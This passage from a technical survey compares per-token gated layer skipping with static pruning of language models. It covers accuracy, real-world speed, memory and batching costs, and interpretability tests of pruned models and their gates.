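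|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0% | 0% | 36.5% | 3,452 s |
| Static, from profiling | 33% | 20% | 28.5% | 2,250 s |
| L2A | 34% | 24% | 35.9% | 2,380 s |
| Static, from search | 40% | 40% | 33.5% | 2,290 s |
| L2A with b = 0.6 | 47% | 31% | 35.8% | 2,305 s |

L2A leads the profiled baseline by 7.4 points and the searched one by 2.3. The searched baseline skips more layers than the profiled one and twice as many heads, takes almost the same time, and scores five points higher. It is closer to the best fixed subset, so 2.3 points is the more realistic estimate of what the gates add. At a budget of 0.8, L2A leads the searched baseline by 1.2 points.

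Even that lead may partly reflect unequal training. Chen and colleagues match the baselines on time and sparsity, but they don't describe giving the static models the LoRA training or distillation that L2A received. Removing distillation alone cut L2A's score from 35.8% to 14.4%.

The paper's dense baseline is also strangely weak. Its Llama-3-8B scores 32.2% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, although Men and colleagues measured 55.0% for the older Llama-2-13B. Its Qwen-3-4B scores 48.5% on GSM8K, while Sok and colleagues measured 86.1% for the same model. Something in the prompts or answer format seems to lower every model's score, and a two-point lead might disappear in a better set-up. The paper also does not explain why peak memory falls from 4.5 to 3.1 gigabytes when L2A skips layers, even though a gated model normally has to keep all its layers in memory.

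In one of their experiments, the training data strongly affected how much computation a gated model used. A version trained only on web text skipped 55% of the layers, and its score on a programming benchmark fell from 12.8% to 6.5%. A version trained only on GSM8K skipped 10%, with no drop in score. Neither version can be fairly compared with a static model with 25% or 33% of its layers removed, because they use different amounts of computation.

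### A static control with the same information

Steimle and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of this kind, on experts instead of layers. Their static control needs no calibration and lowers the number of experts per token from eight to a smaller number that is the same for every token and layer. They compared it with four skipping methods that adjust the number for each token, some with thresholds and one with a trained predictor. They measured how many experts actually ran during each test and varied each method's settings to cover many budgets.

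On two text models, no method beat the control consistently. The largest gain was about 2.6 points, at roughly one expert per token, where the models had already lost half or more of their performance. Two of the methods were mostly worse than the control. Calibrating on the benchmarks' own training questions helped some methods, but not enough to change the result. Steimle and colleagues had to rebuild most of the methods because the original code was missing or incomplete, which may have put some at a disadvantage. They reproduced published results as a check.

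On Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, MoDES beat the simple control by a wide margin, mostly because it treated images and text differently. A fixed rule can do this too. When Steimle and colleagues gave the control separate settings for image and text tokens, it matched or beat MoDES at every budget above one expert per token. With one expert for each image token and eight for each text token, the control lost 4.1% of the original performance, compared with more than 30% when every token had one expert. Similarly, the shared selections in Instruction-Following Pruning worked almost as well as a new selection for each prompt.

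The result applies only partly to layers. With fewer experts, the built-in router can still pick different experts for each token, so this control is closer to gates that always run 24 layers than to static pruning. The experiment therefore tests whether giving some tokens more computation than others helps, and shows little benefit. It does not test whether choosing different units for each token works better than always using the same ones. A trained fixed mask would test that for SkipGPT.

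## What the savings are worth in time and memory

Skipping half of a model's arithmetic could at best double its speed. How close a method gets to that limit depends on hardware and software, and according to *SkipOPU*, papers on gates like SkipGPT's have mainly reported the theoretical saving. A gated model that is more accurate than a statically pruned one at equal sparsity can still take more time and memory to run.

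### Speed and accuracy in one benchmark

In *Beyond FLOPs*, Hu and colleagues timed the main kinds of pruning with the same software on the same Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. They pruned 12.5%, 25%, 37.5% or 50% of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, repaired most of the pruned models with LoRA, and tested them on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of pruning, they tried several published methods and kept the most accurate, which was SkipGPT among the gated methods.

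Hu and colleagues timed prefill and decode separately, over a range of text lengths and batch sizes. They skipped randomly chosen tokens or layers at the target rate instead of using the trained gates, and timed 50 runs of each of three random patterns. Trained gates tend to skip more attention than MLP work, so their real speeds would differ somewhat.

The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B. A speed of 1.5 is 1.5 times that of the dense model. The accuracy loss is relative, so a drop from 71.5% to 60.5% counts as a 15.4% loss.

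| | Accuracy loss | Prefill speed | Decode speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static depth pruning, 25% | 10.6% | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| Static width pruning, 25% | 12.6% | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Gating for each token, 25% | 3.9% | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Static depth pruning, 50% | 30.3% | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Static width pruning, 50% | 26.1% | 1.77 | 1.70 |
| Gating for each token, 50% | 15.4% | 1.44 | 1.10 |

Gating keeps far more accuracy than the other methods at equal sparsity, although its models had 10,000 steps of repair training and theirs had 5,000. But it is the slowest method in every comparison. With 25% skipped, the gated model is less accurate than the dense one and decodes more slowly.

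### The same comparison at equal time

Hu and colleagues found that gating at 50% sparsity decodes only as fast as static depth pruning at 23%. A fair comparison therefore sets the gated model against a static model with about a quarter of its layers removed. The static model loses 10.6% of its accuracy and the gated model loses 15.4%, although gating is more accurate when both methods do the same amount of arithmetic.

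The averages in the table look even worse for gating. Static pruning reaches a speed of 1.12 with only 12.5% of the layers removed, at a loss of 2.8%, while the gated model's decode speed is 1.10. The paper does not explain why the 1.10 differs from the 23% figure, but static pruning does better than gating by either figure.

In prefill, the gated model does better than static depth pruning. At 50% sparsity it is as fast as static pruning at 38%, and it loses slightly less accuracy than the 18.0% that static pruning loses at 37.5%. The advantage is larger for smaller cuts. Gating at 37.5% sparsity loses 5.2% for a prefill speed of about 1.24, while static pruning loses twice as much for a speed of 1.29.

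Most requests involve both phases, so the total speedup depends on how long each one takes. Suppose the dense model needs 2 seconds to read a prompt and 8 seconds to write the answer. At the speeds in the table, gating at 50% takes 2/1.44 + 8/1.10 = 8.7 seconds and static depth pruning at 25% takes 7.6 seconds. If reading takes 8 seconds and writing 2, gating takes 7.4 seconds and static pruning 7.7. The gated model is then slightly faster than the pruned one but still less accurate.

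The fastest method in prefill depends on how much accuracy loss is acceptable. On Llama-3.1-8B, static depth pruning is fastest up to a loss of about 4%, gating from 5% to 16%, and static width pruning from 17% to 26%. In prefill on Qwen3-4B, gating is fastest only between 6% and 10%. In decoding on Qwen3-4B, static depth pruning is fastest up to a loss of 18% and static width pruning beyond that, so gating is never fastest.

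### Why skipped arithmetic still takes time

A graphics processor multiplies matrices in blocks called tiles, each covering several tokens. Suppose eight tokens fill two tiles of four, and only tokens 1, 3, 5 and 7 need to go through a layer. Each tile contains two of these tokens, so the processor computes both tiles and saves nothing. If the software first gathers the four tokens into one tile, the processor can skip the other and do half the work. The software then has to scatter the results back to their original positions.

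Gathering the tokens that don't skip a computation saves time only when there are many tokens. Hu and colleagues timed one matrix multiplication with half the tokens skipping. The gated version was 1.8 times as fast as the dense one with 8,192 tokens, but ran at 43% of the dense speed with 64. A long prompt supplies thousands of tokens at once, but during decoding each request supplies only one per step.

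Gates also add work of their own, such as computing the scores and sorting the tokens. In the benchmark, time spent outside the main matrix multiplications rose by 42% in prefill and 62% in decode. If a dense decode step takes 80 milliseconds for matrix multiplications and 20 for everything else, halving the first part and adding 62% to the second gives 40 + 32 = 72 milliseconds. The gated model is then 1.4 times as fast as the dense one, instead of 1.7 times as fast without the added work.

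The third cause is that decoding often spends most of its time reading weights from memory, and all the requests in a batch share that reading. In *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025) timed Llama-2-70B on a recent Nvidia chip. One decoding step took 25.4 milliseconds with 16 requests and 28.1 with 47. Letting two thirds of the tokens skip a layer therefore saves only about a tenth of the layer's time. Static pruning deletes the layer, which removes the need to read its weights.

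*vSkipper* measures the combined effect of all these overheads on FlexiDepth, a published gated version of Llama-3-8B that skips an average of 8 of its 32 layers. In a standard text-generation program, FlexiDepth decoded 21% more slowly than the dense model with one request and 15% more slowly with eight.

### What stays in memory

At 16 bits per weight, Llama-3.1-8B takes about 16 gigabytes of memory. Permanently deleting a quarter of its layers frees about 3.5 gigabytes. The KV cache takes another 128 kilobytes per token, or about a gigabyte for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, and the deletion saves a quarter of that too.

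A gated model keeps all its layers in memory, and FlexiDepth adds 480 megabytes of its own weights. *vSkipper* also keeps the complete KV cache.

Reusing the entries of an earlier layer saves cache memory, up to 25.4% in *SkipOPU*. But memory delivers data fastest in long continuous runs, and the reused entries are scattered across the layers where each token last ran. Storing a copy for every layer would make the reads continuous again but use up the memory saved. *SkipOPU* avoids this tradeoff with a custom chip design that keeps the reused entries in fast on-chip memory, which ordinary graphics processors can't do in the same way.

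### Eight requests in one batch

A gate that decides for a whole request can lose nearly all its savings when a server processes requests in batches. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each input skips a fixed set of 16 with probability one half, independently of the other inputs. A single input then skips 25% of the layers on average. In a batch of eight, the processor can skip those 16 layers only if all eight inputs skip them, which happens with probability (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. The expected saving is therefore 50%/256, or about 0.2%.

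| Inputs in the batch | Chance that all skip | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Real decisions are not independent, but requiring a whole batch to exit together still prevents most skipping. Liu and colleagues tested early exit, where a token that looks easy skips all the layers above a certain point. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, about half the tokens exited early when each request ran alone. In batches of 64, where tokens could exit only if all of them qualified, 0.5% exited on GSM8K and 0.1% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Requiring only a majority to qualify produced many more exits but forced some tokens out too early, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21.6% to 3.2%.

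One remedy is to batch inputs that have the same skip decisions. If eight waiting inputs skip half the layers and eight skip none, running them as two separate batches restores the full 25% saving. The server needs the decisions before it forms the batches, though, and some requests have to wait for similar ones to arrive.

Another remedy is to gather the running tokens separately at each layer, so that no request has to agree with the others. This recovers the arithmetic but not the weight reading. *vSkipper* gives a formula for when it pays during decoding on an A100, an older Nvidia processor. Running the gates costs 2.67 milliseconds per step. FlexiDepth's gates cover 16 layers and skip about half the time, so for every token in the cache, a step avoids reading 4 kilobytes in eight layers, or 32 kilobytes. The processor reads 1.94 terabytes per second. The saving covers the cost only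 when the cache holds more than

2.67 ms × 1.94 TB/s ÷ 32 KB ≈ 158,000 tokens

Gating would save about 0.14 milliseconds on eight requests of 1,000 tokens each but add 2.67 milliseconds of overhead. With 200 such requests, it would save 3.4 milliseconds, enough to outweigh the overhead. vSkipper therefore decodes with the dense model when the server is quiet and turns the gates on when it is busy.

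Liu and colleagues read the weights less often by grouping tokens from different steps. Suppose 90% of tokens can exit after a quarter of the layers. Their system, DREX, can run only that quarter for three steps and the full model on the fourth. Together, the four steps take 3·0.25 + 1 = 1.75 times as long as one step of the dense model. A request whose token needs the upper layers waits for the fourth step. On average, each request produces 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44 tokens in that time, so decoding is about twice as fast as in the dense model.

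In tests on Llama-2-70B with simulated exits at these rates, DREX ran 2.2 times as fast. It also let waiting requests continue from a guessed token, which it checked later. Gathering tokens within each step gained at most 7%. Current early-exit models, however, can rarely exit this often without losing quality. On news summaries, these models ran 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast with little loss of quality, but on GSM8K exiting lowered accuracy by up to 33 points.

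### A busy server

*vSkipper* tested FlexiDepth in SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. Both systems received the same prompts at the same times and had to generate answers of the same length. When the server was near capacity, vSkipper cut the average response time by 36.8% on GSM8K and 13.6% on BBH.

These large gains come mostly from shorter queues. In the simplest queueing model, the average response time is 1/(capacity − arrivals). A server that can handle 100 requests a minute and receives 95 responds in 12 seconds on average. Raising its capacity by 10% cuts this to 4 seconds, although each request takes only slightly less work. When the server was overloaded, vSkipper completed 11.3% more requests per second on GSM8K and 7.4% more on BBH. These throughput gains are a better guide to the computation it saved.

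Even these gains depend on both models writing answers of equal length. When each model stopped on its own, FlexiDepth wrote 330 tokens per GSM8K request and the dense model wrote 116. The gated model got stuck repeating itself more often, and 99 of its 3,600 requests ran until the context was full, against 3 for the dense model. Its average response took 38.2 seconds, compared with 22.4 for the dense model. The effect was reversed on a set of questions about passages of text, where FlexiDepth wrote shorter answers and finished sooner. Speed per token is therefore not enough to show how long a pruned model takes to answer, and this applies to static pruning too.

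### How predictable the cost is

In *Beyond FLOPs*, models with static depth pruning at 50% decoded 1.89 to 1.94 times as fast as the dense model across the settings tested, while gated models decoded 0.76 to 1.44 times as fast. An engineer can plan a server around the pruned model's speed after a few measurements, but a gated model may be faster or slower than the dense one depending on text length and batch size.

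A gated model's running time also varies with the input. The sparsity target that Zhao and colleagues set for SkipGPT, for example, holds only on average. A few slow requests can matter more than the average if a service promises answers within, say, one second. A statically pruned model that takes 0.95 seconds for requests of a given length always meets that deadline. A gated model that averages 0.85 seconds but takes 1.1 seconds on one request in ten misses it for 10% of requests. Researchers have also found that people can craft inputs that make such adaptive networks compute more than usual, so the slowest request in a test is not a safe upper limit.

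Grouping tokens across steps also adds delays. In DREX's tests on Llama-2-70B, the longest pause between two tokens of an answer, measured at the 99th percentile of requests, was up to 2.64 times as long as the dense model's. An operator can set a maximum pause, which makes DREX run the upper layers more often. With a strict limit, its speed fell from 2.2 to about 1.5.

Switching the gates on under load also makes answer quality depend on how busy the server is. FlexiDepth on vSkipper scored 77.3% on GSM8K at moderate load, when decoding ran on the dense model, and 74.0% near capacity, when 90% of decoding used the gates.

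### Quotas, shared masks and better kernels

Mixture-of-Depths, an earlier gated method, gives every layer the same quota of tokens, as GateSkip does. In *Beyond FLOPs*, it scored 0.9 points below SkipGPT on Qwen3-4B at 25% sparsity and 3.1 points below at 50%, so the equal quota lowers the score only slightly for moderate cuts. But every layer still processes some tokens, so the processor has to read all the weights during decoding.

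SkipDecode uses a different quota, which also avoids gaps in the KV cache. Each token in an answer may run at most as many layers as the token before it, so earlier tokens have always stored the keys and values it needs. In *River-LLM*, Shen and Zou (2026) compared this rule with other ways of handling tokens that skip layers in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The rule was faster than the common fix of computing the missing entries from the state at which a token exited, although it restricts where tokens can exit more. Letting each token exit freely would have made the model 3.3 times as fast if there were no overhead, but existing methods achieved little of this speedup.

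Shen and Zou's own method replaces the skipped layers with compressed copies that run 2.4 times as fast and also fill the cache. It made generation 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast, but tokens in a batch can switch to the compressed copies only when all of them qualify, so the batch problem returns.

Deciding once per prompt makes the amount of computation per token known before the answer begins. Instruction-Following Pruning then needs no gathering, because it caches a small dense model for the prompt. However, eight prompts in a batch may need eight different small models, and three of these together have as many parameters as the full nine-billion-parameter model. IG-Pruning suits batching better because each request uses one of the same 16 masks. A server can group requests with the same mask and skip the same attention and MLP sublayers for the whole group. Filling a batch of eight for each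 mask takes 128 requests, so a server with few requests would have to delay some or run smaller batches.

Better kernels, the programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor, can also recover some of the lost speed. *WIDE* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gates groups of attention heads and MLP columns for each token. Its kernels sort the tokens, check each tile for work, and skip loading data for idle tiles. On a single text of 16,384 tokens with half the work skipped, prefill ran up to 1.68 times as fast as in the dense model, and decoding up to 1.55 times as fast. SkipGPT ran about as fast on the same kernels, so part of its poor result in *Beyond FLOPs* came from the software.

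These kernels could overturn the equal-time result for a single request. The repaired Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.3% with half the work skipped, compared with 71.6% for the dense model. This relative loss of about 10% is close to what static depth pruning lost at 25% in *Beyond FLOPs*, where it decoded only 1.32 times as fast. But the two papers used different graphics processors, and the prefill gains of *WIDE* did not hold up on the older A100, so nobody has yet shown in a direct comparison that the kernels change the result.

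Small batches remain difficult even with these kernels. Eight requests decoding together supply eight tokens, which may all fit into one tile, and sorting them cannot empty that tile unless all eight skip. If each token skips independently with probability one half, this happens one time in 256, as in the batch example.

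## What can be read from a pruned model and from its gates

Static pruning and per-input gating differ in how transparent they make a network, whether transparency means knowing which parts ran, what those parts do, or why the method chose them. Both seem to make a network more transparent because fewer parts contribute to each answer.

| | Static pruning | Per-input gating |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts ran | The same parts for every input | A separate list for each input or token, which the software can record |
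| What the parts do | One smaller network to study, often with new weights after repair | All the parts of the dense model, in many combinations |
| Why the method chose them | A score that anyone can recompute, averaged over calibration texts | A learned function of the state |

The list of parts a model uses is the easiest information to get. An engineer can log every gate decision in SkipGPT, and the log is exact as long as the software skips the parts it records as skipped. A permanently pruned model needs no log, but its list of parts is the same for every input, so it gives no information about any particular one. Finding out what a part does takes separate research, which researchers have usually done on the dense model.

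### Units that keep or change their meaning

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, compared the units of an image classifier, ResNet-50, before and after pruning. They used photographs in which people had labelled the pixels showing particular colors, textures, objects or scenes. A unit counted as interpretable if the area where it responded strongly overlapped enough with the area of one label. Suppose a unit responds strongly to 100 pixels, the label "dog" covers 300, and they share 40. The overlap is 40 of the 360 pixels that either one covers, or 11%, which is above the 5% threshold.

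In one study, researchers removed individual weights, a fifth of the remainder at a time, and retrained the network after each cut. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 17% of the weights were left, when accuracy also began to fall. Pruning never increased that number, so it did not make the network easier to read.

Although the count stayed steady, many of the units changed. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept. So only about 56% (0.8 × 0.7) kept their original meaning, and notes about the dense network would be wrong for nearly half of these units. However, Frankle and Bau retrained almost from the start each time, which gave the units more freedom to change than a short LoRA repair would. They also never removed whole units.

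### Sparse autoencoders on pruned language models

Researchers often study a language model's state with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally each direction, called a feature, has one meaning, such as "this word starts with S". Training autoencoders for every layer takes a lot of compute, so it matters whether those trained on the dense model still work after pruning.

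Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, removed half of the individual weights of several models without any repair, and then applied the dense models' autoencoders. They also proved a limit on the damage. If pruning changes the state from x to x + δ, the autoencoder's typical (root-mean-square) reconstruction error rises by at most

(1 + L)·ε, where ε² is the average of ‖δ‖²

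L is the most that the autoencoder can amplify a change in its input. The effect of pruning therefore depends on how much the removed weights contributed to the state, not on their size. Removing a weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually 10 changes the result by 1, while removing a weight of 0.5 on an input that is usually 0.2 changes it by 0.1. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight, and Wanda, which multiplies weights by activations, would remove the second. SparseGPT minimizes ε more directly.

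The table shows averages for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Dense | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output survives the reconstruction | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Switching off features removes an unwanted association | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Switching off features affects one concept only | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

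For the first row, the experimenters replace the state with the autoencoder's reconstruction and check whether the model still gives the same output. For the second row, an example is a classifier that has learned to guess a person's profession from gender. Switching off the right features should stop it from using gender.

With magnitude pruning, the reconstruction score barely changes, but scores on the two tests that switch features off fall by 57% and 79% from their values on the dense model. Someone who checked only reconstruction would wrongly conclude that the old autoencoder still worked. Gupte and colleagues point out that the reconstruction score can be 0.99 while 5% of the features behave wrongly. With Wanda and SparseGPT the drops are much smaller, but they are still 21–39% in these layers, more than the 15–25% given in the paper's text.

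The theory explains only part of this. It bounds the reconstruction error, which was not the main problem, and it ranks SparseGPT above Wanda, although Wanda did better on most of the tests. On Mistral-7B, magnitude pruning left the score for unwanted associations unchanged at 0.363 but cut the one-concept score from 0.050 to 0.021. Switching off a feature in that pruned model could still have the intended effect while disturbing more of everything else.

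The damage was greatest in the middle layers, although pruning directly changed their states the least. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to damage carried up from earlier layers. So a layer can still need a new check even if pruning hardly changed it directly.

The inequality also applies to a deleted layer, since it holds whatever caused the change. For an autoencoder that reads the state just after the deleted layer's position, δ is the layer's whole update with its sign reversed. Because Block Influence does not measure changes in length, deleting a low-scoring layer can still move the state far from those the autoencoder was trained on. However, the experiments covered only the removal of single weights, and LoRA repair would change the states again.

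### New autoencoders for a pruned model

One could instead train a new autoencoder on the pruned model and look for the old features in it. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, did this for three models with one or two billion parameters. They counted a feature as surviving if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in the new autoencoder. With 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights removed, 67% of the features survived under Wanda and 52% under magnitude pruning. Rarely active features survived much more often than common ones (76% compared with 15% under magnitude pruning).

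These survival rates are probably inflated by the autoencoders' starting values. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting values, only 1–4% of the features matched. A pruned model's features can't match the dense model's more often than that unless something else makes the two dictionaries similar. The comparisons between dense and pruned models use seed 0 as the reference, so both autoencoders probably began with the same random numbers. This would also explain why rare features survive more often, since training adjusts a feature mostly when it is active, and a rarely active one stays close to where it began.

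They also report that surviving features matter no more to the model's output than the others, but their test probably measures mostly reconstruction error. Switching off one surviving feature in the dense Gemma 3 1B changed the output by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.695, compared with 0.696 for one that had not survived. One feature out of 9,216 should rarely have such a large effect. The test passes the state through the autoencoder, which misses 37% of the state's variance, and compares the result with the original output, so every measurement includes the same reconstruction error. Comparing against a reconstruction with nothing switched off would isolate the feature's own effect.

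Their most practical finding is that existing autoencoders can be reused on pruned models. Google's published autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B missed 1.1% of the variance on the dense model and 2.4% after Wanda had removed half the weights. It still described the pruned model's states accurately even though that model no longer worked, its perplexity having risen from 64 to 34,020.

Together, the two papers suggest three tests of the final model, run in order after any repair. The first checks the reconstruction, the second checks whether features are active on the right inputs, and the third checks whether switching them off still has the known effect. Passing only the first test is weak evidence that the earlier findings still hold.

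### The same output from different parts

Gates don't remove the need for this research, because a correct answer with a sublayer skipped doesn't prove that the sublayer was irrelevant to that input. A network of three units illustrates the problem.

Suppose that unit A outputs 1, unit B outputs 2, unit C computes max(0, 2A − B), and the network outputs B + C. In the dense network, C outputs 0, so the result of 2 comes entirely from B. Without B, C outputs 2 and the result is still 2. Any test that measures B's importance by how much the output changes when B is removed therefore gives it a score of zero, even though the pruned network now gets its answer from C instead of B.

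Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that pruning an image classifier, VGG-16, to reproduce its response to an image can select units that were silent in the original network. For each of 1,000 images, they looked for a small set of units that could reproduce the response with 90% of the units left out. They built one pruning method to exploit this deliberately, and 69% of the units it kept had been silent. An existing method, which learns a gate for every unit separately for each image, also selected silent units. These were about 8% of its selection when the gates started fully open, and more when the gates started at random values.

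To see what the selected units encoded, the researchers generated images that produced the strongest response from each set. For a photograph of figs, when units were chosen by their contribution to the original response, the generated images showed figs. When the sets were found by pruning, the images had no recognizable relation to the photograph, except with the method whose gates started open.

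SkipGPT's gates have the same problem. Neither the language loss nor the sparsity penalty used to train them depends on how the dense model reached its answer. A closed gate therefore means that the model could skip the sublayer with an acceptable increase in loss. The dense model may still have used that sublayer. The decision also depends on the other gates. When two sublayers do the same job, chance during training may determine which one the model skips.

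### Which sublayers SkipGPT skips

Routes can still show which parts of a model are dispensable. Zhao and colleagues examined the gates of LLaMA-2-13B before the LoRA repair, while the original weights were unchanged. They trained five versions with different sparsity targets and counted the sublayers each skipped on 50 sentences. Every version skipped attention more often than MLPs.

GateSkip gives some support to this in a different model, a one-billion-parameter Llama. When Laitenberger and colleagues allowed only attention to be skipped, accuracy on written reasoning was 14.9% with 15% of the computation saved. Accuracy was 7.8% when they allowed only MLPs to be skipped and 23.2% when they allowed both, so the best routes used some of each.

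SkipGPT skips attention more often than MLPs, but the size of the gap depends partly on its training penalty, which counts an attention run and an MLP run equally. If the penalty counted parameters, skipping an MLP would reduce it about twice as much as skipping attention, and the gates would probably skip more MLPs. The result shows that skipping one attention run usually hurts performance less than skipping one MLP run, which is a narrower claim than that attention is more redundant.

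Zhao and colleagues then ran a version with 45% sparsity on 50 long texts and averaged the gates' decisions over windows of 100 tokens. The model used more attention and fewer MLPs on later tokens. They suggest that it needs its MLPs early on to identify the kind of text, and later relies on attention to retrieve information. A simpler explanation is that attention becomes more useful as the number of earlier tokens grows. One could distinguish the two explanations by joining two unrelated texts. MLP use should jump at the join if the MLPs identify the kind of text, but not if only the amount of context matters.

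Either way, the pattern conflicts with SkipDecode's rule that each token may run at most as many layers as the one before it. That rule is based on the assumption that later tokens are easier to predict and need less computation. SkipGPT's gates suggest that this assumption may be right for MLPs but wrong for attention, though the evidence comes from only one model at one level of sparsity.

### What GateSkip's gate values measure

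GateSkip's gates scale each update, so their values seem to indicate how much a layer matters to a token. In a word problem about a man selling horses, Laitenberger and colleagues found lower values for prepositions, pronouns and articles than for content words. Punctuation and the start-of-text marker had the highest values. On three sets of questions, the marker's average was about 0.01 above any other token's, and the next few tokens were less than 0.001 apart. In the attention sublayers of layers 6 to 9, numbers had higher values than other kinds of words. Values for the MLPs were high nearly everywhere.

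How much a layer changes a token depends on the size of the update as well as the gate value. A gate of 0.70 on an update of length 2 adds a vector of length 1.4 to the state, while a gate of 0.69 on an update of length 10 adds one of length 6.9. A layer can also learn to make up for a low gate by producing larger updates. Gate values are useful mainly for ranking tokens within one layer.

Because the opening marker had a high value, Laitenberger and colleagues questioned the idea behind the sink scores of Sok and colleagues, that attention heads use the marker as a place to put unneeded weight. The two findings are compatible because the gate controls updates to the marker's own state, not the attention it receives from other tokens. If many heads depend on the marker, its state may need to have a precise form, and skipping its updates could then harm the model's performance.

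Laitenberger and colleagues also suggest using gate values for safety, either to check refusals or to cancel a request when dangerous words have high values. Their evidence is one prompt asking for instructions to build a chemical weapon, in which the words "chemical weapon" and "please" stood out with high values. Content words had high values in the horse problem too, so "chemical weapon" might stand out because it is the most specific phrase in the sentence. Comparing it with a harmless request of the same form, such as one for instructions to make a chocolate cake, would help test this. Changing the gates on "chemical weapon" and seeing whether the refusal changes would be a stronger test.

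### Reading a gate's formula

Most of these gates are simple enough that we can say more exactly why a particular one opened. The SkipGPT gate from the training example had a skip column of (0.5, −1) and a run column of (0.3, 0.5). Subtracting the skip column from the run column gives (−0.2, 1.5), and the gate runs the sublayer when the dot product of this vector with the state is positive. For the state (2, 1), the dot product is −0.4 + 1.5 = 1.1, so the gate opens.

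The individual numbers in a state rarely have a meaning, but a sparse autoencoder can replace them with features that do. Suppose it describes the state (2, 1) as the sum of a feature for "number", with direction (1, 1), and a feature for "first word of a sentence", with direction (1, 0). The "number" feature contributes −0.2 + 1.5 = 1.3 to the gate's score, and the "first word" feature contributes −0.2. The gate opened because the token is a number, even though it is also the first word of a sentence. A real model would have dozens of active features plus a reconstruction error, and the autoencoder would have to fit the pruned model. This analysis explains the decision only in terms of the gate's input, not why training made the gate open for numbers.

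### Testing whether gates respond to the input

It makes sense to check that a gate sometimes closes before asking why it opens. *Batch-Shaping for Learning Conditional Channel Gated Networks* (2019) counts a gate as constant if it is on, or off, for more than 99% of inputs. The paper compares two gated versions of the image classifier ResNet34, trained to the same sparsity of 60%. The version trained with only a penalty on open gates reached that sparsity by turning many gates off permanently. The other version had an extra loss that compared each gate's values across a batch of images with a target distribution, which pushed the gate to open for some images and close for others. Most gates in this version depended on the image, including one that opened mainly for large animals in water.

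The extra loss also improved the results. On CIFAR-10, larger gated networks trained without it did no better than a smaller one that used about the same computation. On ImageNet, the gated ResNet34 trained with it reached 72.6% accuracy, while the ordinary ResNet18 reached 69.8% with similar average computation.

Counting how often a gate opens shows how much it varies but not what it varies with. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, use mutual information, which measures how much one learns about the input from seeing the route. If it is zero, the route is independent of the input. Suppose half of all images show cats and half show dogs. A gate that opens for every cat and no dog gives one bit of information about the animal. A gate that opens for half of the cats and half of the dogs varies just as much but gives none, although it may respond to something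 else, such as the background. One can test for a link between routes and labels by training a small classifier to guess the label from the route and checking whether it beats chance. Li and colleagues train their gates to make the label easy to guess, which makes the routes easier to interpret. A link between routes and labels in their network is therefore weak evidence about gates trained only to save computation.

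Neither measure shows whether the variation is useful. Running each input on another input's route tests this. In the three-block example, input A's error was 0.02 on its own route and would be 0.40 on B's, so those gates adapt usefully. If swapping routes makes no difference, the variation is arbitrary, and a fixed subset of layers would probably work as well. Shuffling the routes among a set of inputs, using each exactly once, keeps the total number of layer runs the same. For per-token gates, the texts must be the same length.

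The effect of swapping routes can depend on which inputs are paired. Instruction-Following Pruning did something close to a swap when it used one selection for all prompts of a task, and accuracy hardly changed. Swapping routes between two mathematics questions could therefore have little effect even if swapping between a mathematics question and a coding question greatly reduced accuracy. A thorough test would report both kinds of swap.

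A swap test is especially important for GateSkip because its quota ensures that in every layer some tokens run and others skip, whatever the gates have learned. Even gates with random weights would pass a test that checked only for variation.

### LayerRoute's nine middle layers

*LayerRoute* addresses these questions directly and shows how hard they are to settle. The method adds a gate to each of the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which decides once for the whole input whether to run that layer. The gate averages the states of all tokens into one vector h, calculates s = w·h + b, and runs the layer if s is positive. The term w·h depends on the input, but the bias b does not. Training also adds LoRA matrices and a penalty on open gates.

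Sikdar trained the model ten times with different random seeds and found the same pattern each time. Layers 8 to 16 had an average gate value of 0.273, which counts as mostly skipping, and all the other layers had 0.727. Across the ten runs, these averages varied by no more than 0.004. *LayerRoute* presents this as a reproducible structure that the method converges to.

But the gates started training at nearly the same values. To get them moving, Sikdar set the bias to −1 in layers 8 to 16 and to +1 everywhere else, which the sigmoid function turns into gate values of 0.269 and 0.731. After 3,000 training steps, the average in each group had moved by only 0.004. All ten runs started with the same biases, so their agreement comes from those biases and is no evidence that the middle layers are the ones this model can best do without. A run that gave the lower bias to a different set of nine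 layers would test that.

Sikdar also tested whether the bias might dominate and make the gates a fixed mask. The test compared the real decision for each held-out input with the decision from the bias alone. In layers 8 to 16, the two differed for 67% to 100% of the inputs, with a median of 93% (the abstract gives 87–100%). Sikdar concludes that the gates adapt to the input.

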